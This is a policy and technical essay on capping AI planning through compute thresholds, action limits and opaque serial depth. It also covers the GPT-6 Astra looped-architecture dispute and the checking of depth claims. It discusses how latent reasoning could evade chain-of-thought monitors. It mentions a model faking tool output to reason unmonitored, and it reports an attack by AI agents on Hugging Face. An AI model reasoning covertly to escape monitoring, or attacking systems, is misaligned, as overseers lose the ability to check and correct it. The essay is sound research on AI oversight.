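A model above the threshold could lack internal planning. A developer could train the memorising maze network on its one maze until its training compute passed $10^{25}$ operations, and the network could still have learned only a list of turns. Nobody would pay for this, and the AI Act wouldn't treat the result as a general-purpose model. Whether real language models above the threshold plan depends on the definition. If preparing words in advance counts as planning, they probably do, because much smaller models already do this. Under the narrower definition, which requires a model to compare sequences of future actions, nobody has shown whether any general-purpose model above $10^{25}$ plans, so the share of models that a threshold would wrongly treat as planners is unknown.

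This makes compute useful in one part of the redrafted statute and useless in another. The statute left "covered model" undefined, and compute could fill the gap:

> A covered model is a general-purpose model whose training, including reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data, took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

A developer would know before training whether it was likely to need the regulator's tests, and the regulator would know whose models to test. But the rule would still need a definition of a planning function, which would be just as difficult to apply. Replacing that definition with a ban on models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP would make the rule enforceable, but it would ban large models whether or not they plan. Cohen and colleagues accept something like that drawback for long-term planning agents, because they think the alternative is worse.

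### Counting actions instead of operations

Osogami agrees that training compute is too crude a measure for agents that reason while they work, and he doubts that counting the compute they use while running would help. Several people may run the same agent at once, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut. An agent can store the results of a long calculation and reuse them later with almost no further computation. It can also fine-tune itself on a plan it found by searching, then carry out the whole plan in one step.

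His limit on consecutive unsupervised actions avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on how the agent reaches its decisions. A developer would give the regulator a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit, an explanation of how actions count towards it, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. An inspector could then check the agent's logs against the limit.

Suppose a regulator required a person to check the board after every ten moves the Sokoban network made. The network could still work out a 50-move route before its first move, and a program that follows walls without planning would have to stop for the same checks. The limit therefore restricts how much of a plan an agent can carry out before anyone checks, but it doesn't detect which agents plan. For someone concerned about the harm a plan could do, that restriction may be more valuable than knowing the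 plan exists.

Actions are hard to count. Osogami suggests leaving out the tokens a model writes and counting only actions with a tangible effect, such as calls to outside software. An email to a thousand people might then count as one action, while a thousand separate emails might count as a thousand. Several agents can also divide a task, so 50 agents limited to 100 actions each can together take 5,000 towards the same goal. Osogami would represent their joint behaviour as a network of connected actions and limit its total size. He says he has no solution for agents that work together without anyone having arranged it.

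Regulators would also struggle to gather enough evidence. Before allowing ten actions in a row, they would need experience showing that all sequences of nine carry very low risk. With 20 permitted actions, there are $20^9$, or about 500 billion, such sequences. Testers and users will see only a small fraction of them, and a capable planner might choose one of the others because it achieves something unusual.

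The rule also has no natural stopping point. Each extension adds one action to a length that has proved safe, so after enough extensions the limit could reach thousands of actions, a length that Osogami himself says we can't be certain is safe. He finds the same reasoning behind compute thresholds, where good experience with models at $10^{24}$ FLOP is used to justify accepting models at $10^{25}$. He intends the process to be slow, which would give people time to notice trouble, but the limit could still eventually reach an unsafe length.

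For enforcement, Osogami proposes that the agent count its own actions and shut down when it reaches the limit. This would put the safeguard inside the system that the rule is meant to restrain. It would be safer to put the counter in the ordinary software that passes the agent's commands to the outside world, and an inspector could read that software's code.

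## Limits on hidden serial computation as a substitute

Unlike training compute and the number of unsupervised actions, the other stand-in from step 4 depends on how a model works inside. It limits the computation a model does between readable steps. Researchers at Google DeepMind measure the longest such computation with a number called opaque serial depth, which a law could cap.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

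In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. If layer 30 computes an intermediate result, layers 31 and above can use it, at the same token or at later ones. Layers 1 to 30 can use it only if the model writes a token that carries the result, because each new token enters at the bottom layer. To do 1,000 dependent steps, a model with 60 layers must therefore either fit many steps into each layer or write some intermediate results as tokens.

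Making the model wider doesn't remove this limit, because extra width only lets it do more things at once. Some long calculations can be split into parts that run in parallel. For example, one can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the 512 results in pairs, and so on. But if each step needs the result of the one before, there may be no such shortcut. Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. In theory, a transformer that writes $T$ intermediate tokens can carry out any logical calculation of about $T$ elementary steps.

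There seems to be no shortcut for general planning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a 1987 proof by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that planning in Markov decision processes is P-complete. In these processes, each action has a known cost and leads to each possible next state with a known probability, and the planner has to find the actions with the lowest expected total cost.

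P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NC is the class of problems that a reasonable number of processors, working in parallel, can solve in far fewer rounds, growing no faster than a fixed power of $\log n$. A P-complete problem is among the hardest in P, because a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists:

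$$\mathrm{NC} \neq \mathrm{P}$$

If this unproven conjecture is true, no network of reasonable size whose depth grows only with $\log n$ can find the best plan in every Markov decision process. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

The theorem supports a cap less strongly than it may appear to, because it concerns exactly optimal plans for ever larger problems. It doesn't rule out finding good plans for a problem of a given size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that parallel methods work very well when the outcome of every action is certain, as in a maze or in Sokoban. The theory is therefore least reassuring about planners for such problems, which are the kind researchers have found inside a network.

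### From a circuit to a number

The simplest measure of depth would be the number of layers, but engineers don't agree on what a layer is. A step that rescales the activations might or might not count as one, and an attention layer does more work in sequence than a simple multiplication by weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the question by counting elementary operations:

1. Draw the whole computation as a circuit of simple operations. An operation may combine two numbers, by adding them, multiplying them or picking the larger or smaller, or it may apply a function to a single number. Each adds one to the length of a path.
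2. Mark the points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the prompt and every token the model writes.
3. Find the longest path from one readable point to the next that passes through no other readable point.
4. Do this for the shallowest circuit that gives the same outputs, leaving out circuits that are vastly larger than the network.

For the function $f$ that the network computes between readable points, this means

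$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{\text{circuits } C}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

The size limit in the last step excludes lookup tables. An enormous table listing the right output for every possible input could replace any network, and looking up an entry takes few sequential steps. Without the limit, a network that reasons at length could count as shallow.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit equivalent to a large network, but any equivalent circuit gives an upper limit on that minimum depth. A developer who produces one below a legal cap has therefore proved that the model complies on every input, without anyone interpreting the weights. No test for planning offers comparable proof that a model doesn't plan. A circuit above the cap doesn't prove a breach, because a shallower one might exist, so the law should require the developer to produce one below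 the cap.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

- **First hidden layer:** one multiplication and one replacement give a depth of 2. There is only one input, so there is nothing to add.
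- **Second hidden layer:** one multiplication, two rounds to add four products, and one replacement give 4.
- **Output:** one multiplication and two rounds of addition give 3.

The total depth is 9. The network performs many more operations than that, but most run in parallel, and only those that must run one after another add to the depth.

The same method works for Google's Gemma 3 1B, a language model with 26 layers that represents each token with 1,152 numbers. Adding up 1,152 numbers takes 11 rounds. Attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens in 22 of the layers, and all $T$ tokens of the text in the other 4.

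| Part of the model | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a token into numbers | 18 + 1 | 19 |
| Layers that cover 512 tokens | 22 × 169 | 3,718 |
| Layers that cover the whole text | 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) | 604 + 8 log₂ T |
| Final rescaling | 6 + 11 | 17 |
| Scoring the possible next tokens | 1 + 11 | 12 |

Together these come to

$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

The model accepts up to 32,768 tokens, which is $2^{15}$, so its depth is at most $4370 + 8 \times 15 = 4490$. Doubling the text length would add only 8 to this bound.

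Much of this depth has little to do with reasoning. Of the 169 operations in a layer that covers 512 tokens, 71 belong to attention and 28 to the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Another 68 only rescale activations to keep them in a workable range, and the last 2 add results.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also provide a program that calculates depth in seconds, while checking a calculation by hand can take hours. The program gives 5,728 for the same model, about 28% more than the hand calculation, because it follows the model's code as written and misses opportunities to combine operations. Gemma 3 27B has a depth of 11,662 by hand and 14,856 by the program.

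A model's size affects its depth much less than it affects its training compute. The program calculates a depth of 4,096 for a design with 91 billion weights, of which each token uses about 11 billion, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The larger design's depth is lower partly because it has 28 layers instead of 48 and because Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured it on short texts. Still, a depth cap and a compute threshold would clearly pick out different models.

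### Designs with longer hidden computations

Ordinary transformers get deeper very slowly as texts get longer, but some other designs get deeper faster. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain of computation that is never written out can run through the entire text. In latent reasoning, a model carries out several steps of reasoning in its internal numbers instead of writing them as text. Meta's COCONUT method, for example, feeds the model's final activations back in as its next input, with no token in between.

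Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived formulas for how depth grows in each design. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented model with $L = 50$ layers, $D = 4{,}096$ numbers per token, a text of about a million tokens and, for latent reasoning, $K = 10{,}000$ hidden steps. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Invented model |
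|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,600 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 13 million |
| Latent chain of thought | K × L × (log T + log D) | 16 million |

If a model can also store activations in a memory that persists between queries, these quantities do not limit its depth. It can read an entry, do more hidden work on it and store the result, and it can repeat this any number of times.

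Looped transformers fall between these extremes. They repeat a block of layers several times before each token, so running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes how a hidden chain of computation can keep growing across tokens despite a limit on loops per token. Some looped designs save memory by letting later loops overwrite the stored results of earlier ones. With ten loops and room for five sets of results, the sixth loop overwrites the first. The first loop at the next token then reads the sixth loop's results and continues the chain from there. The chain can grow by about five loops per token, or 5,000 over a thousand tokens, although no token gets more than ten. A cap therefore has to cover the longest hidden path in a whole answer.

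### What counts as a readable step

The definition of opaque serial depth leaves whoever calculates it to decide which steps are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given step alone, or asking whether training pushed the step towards human language. They concede that the decision will involve significant judgement.

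Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, show how much a model's measured depth can depend on whether its intermediate states are readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a block of text all at once and revises it in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the draft and a list of numbers for each position. The model's depth is 608,016 if those numbers are unreadable and 23,571, about a twenty-sixth as much, if they are readable. Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure because the model performed just as well when they reduced each list to a few likely words. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would cut the higher figure by about two-thirds.

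A law can't leave a factor of 26 to an expert's discretion. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, which the AI safety organisation published on its blog in September 2026, proposes a fixed standard. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) develop it in a paper with the same title. They call the resulting measure NLS depth. The name is short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth, and a step is readable, or "rooted" in natural language, if it meets three conditions:

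- The model first learned to produce its outputs at that step by imitating material that people understand, which includes computer code and images as well as text.
- The outputs are still limited to tokens that got their meaning in this way. This rules out activations, blends of several tokens, and new tokens that the model has learned to use as a private code.
- Nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

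Without the last condition, a developer could use a natural language autoencoder to turn activations into text, turn the text back into activations at the next step, and claim that the model reasons in English. Sheffield and colleagues would count all of that as hidden. They add that training must not send gradients back through a readable step, because that would adjust its tokens as if they were activations.

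Under this standard, DiffusionGemma's lists of numbers count as unreadable, regardless of what Engels and colleagues found in them. Sheffield and colleagues value that kind of interpretation but expect it to work less well on larger models. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, never makes a step count as unreadable, even if it turns the written reasoning into gibberish. "Readable" therefore describes how the model learned its tokens and doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow them. Sheffield and colleagues chose this definition because a rule about legibility could only be applied after training and would encourage developers to train models to write reasoning that merely looks clean.

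They also changed the counting. Any function of two 32-bit numbers counts as one operation, and the circuit may contain at most $10^{26}$ operations. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per token and a text of $S$ tokens, this gives approximately

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, $L = 26$, $d = 1{,}152$ and $S = 32{,}768$, so the result is

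$$26 \times (4 \times 11 + 15 + 17) = 26 \times 76 = 1976$$

The detailed calculation by Sheffield and colleagues gives an upper limit of 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. Both limits are valid. The lower one comes from merging operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count separately, and from doing much of the rescaling in parallel with other work.

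Among open-weight models (those with published weights) that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with an NLS depth above 17,000. They don't know the figures for closed models but would be surprised if any had more than twice that depth. However, Google DeepMind's program gives a depth of 21,235 for the open-weight Gemma 4 26B A4B. A law with a cap of 17,000 would therefore have to name the counting method to prevent disputes over whether this model complies. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies could report depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, which would partly solve the problem.

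### Depth that does no thinking

One model comes out as much deeper than it ought to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 61 layers, and each of them twice runs a procedure called the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. The procedure takes a small table of numbers and rescales its rows and columns in turn, over and over, until they have the right totals. Every repetition has to wait for the one before, so each run adds about 100 to the depth. Over the whole model this comes to

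$$61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200$$

But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call the high figure a flaw in their definition. If these runs are ignored, a different path becomes the model's longest, and it is 25% shorter.

Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, is also unusually deep for its number of layers, in its case because it uses a relative of the DeltaNet layer, whose memory changes with every token. Engineers normally run such a layer one token at a time, which would make its depth proportional to the length of the text. But the definition uses the shallowest equivalent circuit, and mathematicians have found a parallel version that adds only a moderate amount of depth. Sheffield and colleagues consider this extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from additional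 layers. The memory carries information about what the model has read, whereas DeepSeek's procedure only adjusts 16 numbers.

A regulator could handle DeepSeek's case with a narrow exemption for any part of a model that has no learned weights and takes in fewer than, say, 100 numbers. The developer would have to disclose very little to claim it. Harder cases will probably turn up, and a regulator who decides each one individually would be applying a standard as well as a rule. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a better measure might give less weight to paths with very little computation.

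### What a cap would let through

A clause based on this measure might read:

> A developer must not supply a covered model whose NLS depth exceeds 34,000. This depth is calculated over a whole answer, at the longest input and the most internal repetitions the model permits.

The figure is twice that of the deepest open-weight model Sheffield and colleagues found. An inspector can apply the clause without knowing what planning is, and a developer can design a model to comply with it. But the clause limits hidden serial computation, and a model can plan without much of it.

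The Sokoban network, for example, plans box movements up to 50 steps ahead. It runs its three layers three times before each move, so at most nine layer runs happen in sequence. If each run takes about 20 sequential operations, which is only a rough guess, the serial depth is 180 per move. Because the network carries its memory from move to move, a 100-move game would reach about 18,000, still well under the cap. A cap that excluded such a network on a single move would have to be below 180, which would also exclude Gemma 3 1B, whose depth is 1,954.

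The cap also wouldn't stop much longer plans in principle. Suppose a planner faces 1,000 possible states with ten actions in each, and works backwards from the end. For every state and action, it multiplies the value of each possible next state by its probability (1 sequential operation), adds the 1,000 products (10), adds the cost of the action (1) and picks the best of the ten actions (4). Going back one step therefore takes 16 sequential operations, so a depth of 34,000 has room for more than 2,000 steps. No existing transformer arranges its operations nearly this efficiently. In the star-shaped route tests, GPT-5.4 managed at most seven steps. In practice, the methods models have learned so far limit the length of their plans, and better training could raise that limit without changing the depth.

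A cap on hidden serial computation doesn't restrict planning in text. A reasoning model can write out a thousand routes, compare them and pick one, and its NLS depth will be the same as if it had answered immediately. Exchanging ordinary text doesn't increase the depth of a group of models either. This is intentional, since a monitor can try to read the text. But a buyer who wanted the specimen clause to cover written reasoning can't replace it with the cap.

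The cap also forbids some systems that have nothing to do with planning. For example, a recurrent network that transcribes an hour of speech, with 100 short slices of sound per second, updates its hidden state 360,000 times in sequence. Unless someone finds a parallel version, it will exceed the cap by a wide margin. The definition of "covered model" would help here, because a transcription network is probably far below any compute threshold.

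Depth doesn't measure how much hidden computation runs in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a large group of models exchanging activations instead of text could do vastly more hidden computation than a single recurrent model running for the same time, while being only slightly deeper. They suggest tracking the total number of operations in any system whose parts communicate without readable text.

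### How low a cap would have to be

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very strict. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a 2026 forum post, quotes him as saying that he had asked experts on circuit complexity, whose shared view so far was that "you have to bound it *very low*" to get much out of limiting a circuit's depth. He called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post assumes that he meant layers rather than single operations, because existing models already exceed a few hundred operations.

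A mathematical result in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) supports him. It concerns graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. A maze poses the same problem if we treat each square as a point. Following a route link by link could take as many steps as there are points. A faster method starts by recording which pairs of points have a direct link. One round of checking then finds every pair at most two links apart by looking for a third point that connects them. Combining those results in the same way finds every pair within four links, then eight, and after seven rounds 128.

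Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can do this with two layers per round and 18 others. For $n$ points it needs

$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

layers. A model with 32 layers could therefore handle 128 points, and every two additional layers double the number. This only settles whether a route exists, but the doubling method can also find the shortest route if each entry in the record stores a length instead of a yes or no.

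The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them. It also assumes $n^3$ blank tokens as working space. For 128 points that is about 2.1 million tokens, roughly 16 times the longest text that Gemma 3 27B accepts. Within that model's limit, the method could handle only about 50 points. Merrill and Sabharwal did train small transformers on a different task, which was to track a series of rearrangements of five objects. Each doubling of the series' length required about 4.8 more layers, close to what their theory predicts. So on at least some tasks, a little extra depth can let trained models handle much longer inputs.

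Depth still limits what a model can do. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers whose depth grows only logarithmically can't solve P-complete problems unless NC equals P. This supports using a cap to restrain planning in large, uncertain environments, but a cap doesn't guarantee that a model does no planning.

Estimates of how much extra depth would be dangerous vary widely. The forum post reports experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task that a model can do without written reasoning. Its author isn't very confident in this figure, but if it is right, doubling the depth would multiply the task length by about six. The post also cites Joey Yudelson's estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors. Even a short hidden computation might be dangerous in some cases, because a model could work out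 one trick, such as faking the output of a software tool, and then use it to do further reasoning unmonitored.

Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, had proposed a much looser limit. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, he said that an AI relies mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through recognisable words. The words must make sense to some human readers but needn't describe the reasoning honestly. Roger estimated that one forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, takes about 400 serial operations, so his limit would allow about 250 passes in a row without a readable word.

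His unit is also much larger than Redwood Research's. GPT-3 has 96 layers, 12,288 numbers per token and a maximum of 2,048 tokens, so the approximate formula gives it an NLS depth of

$$96 \times (4 \times 14 + 11 + 17) = 8064$$

which is about 20 times Roger's figure for the same pass. His 100,000 operations would therefore correspond to an NLS depth of about two million, far above the cap of 34,000. Roger was proposing a way to settle a forecast and not a safety limit, and Irving's objection applies to his line with full force.

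Sheffield and colleagues defend NLS depth as a measure because it separates today's transformers from much deeper designs by a very large margin. Even a model as small as Gemma 3 1B would have an NLS depth of about two million if it did 1,000 steps of latent reasoning. Developers can also calculate the depth before training, when the design is still easy to change, whereas they can only test what a model can do without written reasoning once the model exists. Sheffield and colleagues don't claim that a model with an NLS depth below 17,000 is unable to plan in secret.

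That is a good case for a cap with a more modest aim than the specimen clause. Irving is right that a cap near today's depths can't rule out hidden planning, and a cap low enough to rule it out would probably forbid every useful language model. A cap of 34,000 would instead keep hidden reasoning from suddenly becoming a hundred or a thousand times longer, while leaving ordinary transformers room to grow. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training compute keeps increasing fivefold each year, depth will increase by a factor of about $5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$ each year. At that rate, the deepest open-weight models would reach the cap in about three and a half years.

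## The GPT-6 Astra dispute and how an architecture rule would be checked

Anyone can calculate the depth of an open-weight model, but only the developer's staff know the design of a closed one. A cap on depth would therefore do little unless outsiders could check the developer's claims about the design. In September 2026, the only public evidence on the depth of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was what the company said about it, and researchers disagreed about how much that proved.

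### A leak, a charge and a number

On September 1, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra, the technology news site The Information published *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. An anonymous source had told the site that Astra was a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing each token, a technique also called "recurrent depth". According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the worry is that such a model can do more of its thinking "in its head", so it has less need to write notes that people can read. The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the written reasoning readable.

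Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety to date. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, warned that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, notes that Adler wrote this before OpenAI had responded.

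Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours. He blamed "confused reporting" and said the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He didn't deny that Astra uses loops. He said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. When Hashim's publication asked for details, the company referred it back to Pachocki's post.

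This is a good answer if depth is what matters. Astral Codex Ten lays out the argument that companies have added layers to their models for years without complaint, and that adding them by looping is no different. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, made the same point using Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the memory needed to store 44 layers. He wrote that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning.

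A rule against loops would therefore ban Nanbeige4.2-3B but allow an ordinary model of the same depth. This is a good reason to base an architecture rule on depth instead of loops.

### Whether there was a line to cross

Adler's charge assumes that the industry had an agreement. The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose authors came from several leading AI companies, recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor written reasoning. A developer could follow this recommendation and still make a decision that reduces that ability. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out.

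The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, went further in January 2026 with an issue brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that can't do long chains of dependent reasoning without writing them out. This preference would hold until interpretability methods offer similar insight into a model's reasoning. The brief also suggests that a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

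This preference is the closest thing to a written red line, but it would be very hard to break. It applies only when all else is equal, and nobody adopts a looped design unless it is cheaper or better in some way. The Forum also says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Even if the preference were binding, a model with twice GPT-4's depth would probably satisfy it, because such a model still has to write out any long calculation.

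So OpenAI probably broke no rule, and Adler's red line was closer to an expectation that many safety researchers shared. The EU's code of practice is firmer than that. According to The Next Web, it turns the reporting that the 2025 paper recommended into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office may therefore learn more than the public did.

### What the number leaves open

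The table separates what was public in September from what a regulator enforcing a depth cap would still have had to ask.

| Subject | Reported | Stated by OpenAI | Left open in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | Astra uses them, according to one anonymous source | No denial | How many, and over which layers |
| Depth | OpenAI limits the technique | Within a factor of two of GPT-4 | GPT-4's own depth, and whether the count covers a token or a whole answer |
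| Later increases | Nothing | Nothing specific | Whether OpenAI can raise the number of loops after training |
| Effect on written reasoning | Harder to monitor | Monitoring is getting harder, for reasons that don't depend on architecture | How much Astra's loops contribute |
| Outside check | None | More details to come | Who would make one, and with what access |

The comparison with GPT-4 is hard to use because OpenAI never said how many layers GPT-4 has. For illustration, Astral Codex Ten supposes 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four loops. Both sources are outside OpenAI. "Within a factor of two" could also mean anything from half of GPT-4's depth to double.

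Pachocki also didn't say whether he meant the depth behind one token or behind a whole answer. For an ordinary transformer this makes almost no difference, but in some looped designs the hidden chain of computation carries on from one token to the next. Take the supposed 120 layers for GPT-4, and imagine a looped model that runs 120 layers twice for each token. Its depth per token is 240 layers, just inside the factor of two. If the chain grows by one loop with every further token, then over an answer of 1,000 tokens it reaches

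$$240 + 999 \times 120 = 120{,}120$$

layers, about a thousand times GPT-4's depth. If GPT-4 was also as wide as GPT-3 and accepted 8,192 tokens, the approximate formula for NLS depth gives it about 10,000. The imaginary model would then have a depth of about 21,000 per token, well under the proposed cap of 34,000, but would exceed the cap about 300 times over when counted across the whole answer. Pachocki's sentence would be true in both cases.

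The harmless reading is more likely, because The Information compared Astra's design with one that Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. According to the forum post, that design passes no more hidden state between tokens than an ordinary transformer does. But a regulator would have to rely on an outsider's interpretation of a leak.

Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement is consistent with Astra having a "dial" that OpenAI has set to a low depth and could easily turn up. A developer can't easily add layers to a finished ordinary model, but the number of loops may be just a setting. He also asked whether a tiny amount of further training would let the model make good use of more loops.

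Research on smaller models is mixed. Geiping and colleagues trained their model with up to 32 loops and then ran it with 64. Nanbeige's developers found that more than two passes brought hardly any gain and made training much slower and more expensive. The forum post adds that one looped design became unpredictable beyond the number of loops it was trained on, and that the largest published looped model, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two. Both findings come from a literature summary that the post's author had an AI model write, so they deserve some caution. The results suggest that increasing the number of loops might achieve little, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they apply to a model like Astra.

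A depth cap can deal with most of this by counting the maximum number of repetitions a model permits, as the clause in the previous section does. An inspector could read that number from the model's code, but would need an experiment to find out what a little more training would do.

Three other OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Micah Carroll, soon made statements similar to Pachocki's. They were in a position to know, but they worked for the same company. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a check of the number by early December 2026. By then Pachocki's statement was also out of date, because it covered OpenAI's "present frontier models" and the company had since released a successor, as Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* shows.

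Verifying Astra's depth would have answered only part of Greenblatt's question. He also asked whether Astra was an unusually large jump in how much a model can work out before it writes anything, and depth alone would not show this. On LatentMathBench, the test of chained arithmetic, Astra managed about seven times as many steps as GPT-4 with at most twice the depth.

### OpenAI's later account of the cause

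In September, Pachocki wrote that monitoring written reasoning was fragile and getting worse, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Korbak, discussing Astra specifically, attributed the decline to the models becoming more intelligent, not to their architecture.

On November 10, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which both men co-wrote. It concludes that a model's reasoning without a chain of thought improves with lower perplexity, which means that the model predicts text better, and with "some architectural changes". The news site Inc. Russia says that the study followed OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked their declining transparency partly to decisions about architecture.

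If that account is right, Korbak's explanation was incomplete. Pachocki's wording is easier to defend, because the architecture can contribute to a decline that also has other causes. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

The study partly supports a depth cap. It gives a regulator a reason to care about architecture, and it comes from a company that had played down architecture's importance two months earlier. But a model that predicts text better can also do more unwritten reasoning at the same depth, which a cap would not prevent. Raschka had made a similar point in September, when he wrote that moving from a smaller model to a larger one has the same effect as adding loops.

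### Checking depth without seeing the design

Companies treat their architectures as trade secrets, so they will resist a check that exposes the whole design to outsiders. Redwood Research published a proposal on September 10 meant to avoid this problem. AI companies would regularly report the depths of their models, and an outside evaluator would verify the reports without having to see the architecture. It could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements to the evaluator.

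The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood Research wants prototypes included because outside scientists need to keep up with new designs, and because a company can abandon a design more easily at an early stage. Companies would also publish their counting method and apply it to open-weight models, so that outsiders could compare the results. Depth would still not fully measure what a group of models could share with one another without writing it down.

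Interviews are much better for checking a model's depth than for checking whether it plans. Engineers choose the number of layers and loops and have to know it to run the model, so they can tell an evaluator how many times each layer can run before the model writes a token. Volkswagen's engineers could similarly explain the hidden switch because they had deliberately built it. But even an honest engineer may not know whether the model compares several plans in its activations.

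But an interview is useful only if the employee feels free to answer. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, who had backed Pachocki's statement a month earlier. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports the reasons the researchers said they were given. Korbak said he was told it was for how he had communicated with METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had invited to investigate an attack by its own AI agents on the company Hugging Face. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said she was told that she had accessed an executive's email. All three had raised concerns about whether people would still be able to follow the models' reasoning.

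OpenAI said that the dismissed employees had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right, and OpenAI's remaining employees can't easily tell either. This is a problem for Redwood Research's proposal, because the next employee to talk to an evaluator has to guess what is safe to say. A depth rule that relies on interviews would need to protect those conversations by law or contract and name the evaluators an employee may talk to.

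OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside assessors, including METR, more than interviews. Under agreements signed on November 16, they can receive source code, technical documentation and copies of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who describes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

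One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims about whether models could work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. None of the four concerns depth. Under the agreement, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

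Under those terms, an interview by itself couldn't contradict the company in public. Source code could, because Google DeepMind's program can calculate a depth from code in seconds. The assessor would also have to confirm that the code it reads is the code the company runs. After that, its report could be very short:

> The Assessor calculated the Model's depth from its source code, over a whole answer and at the Model's maximum number of loops. The Model is 1.4 times as deep as the named open-weight model, counted by the same published method.

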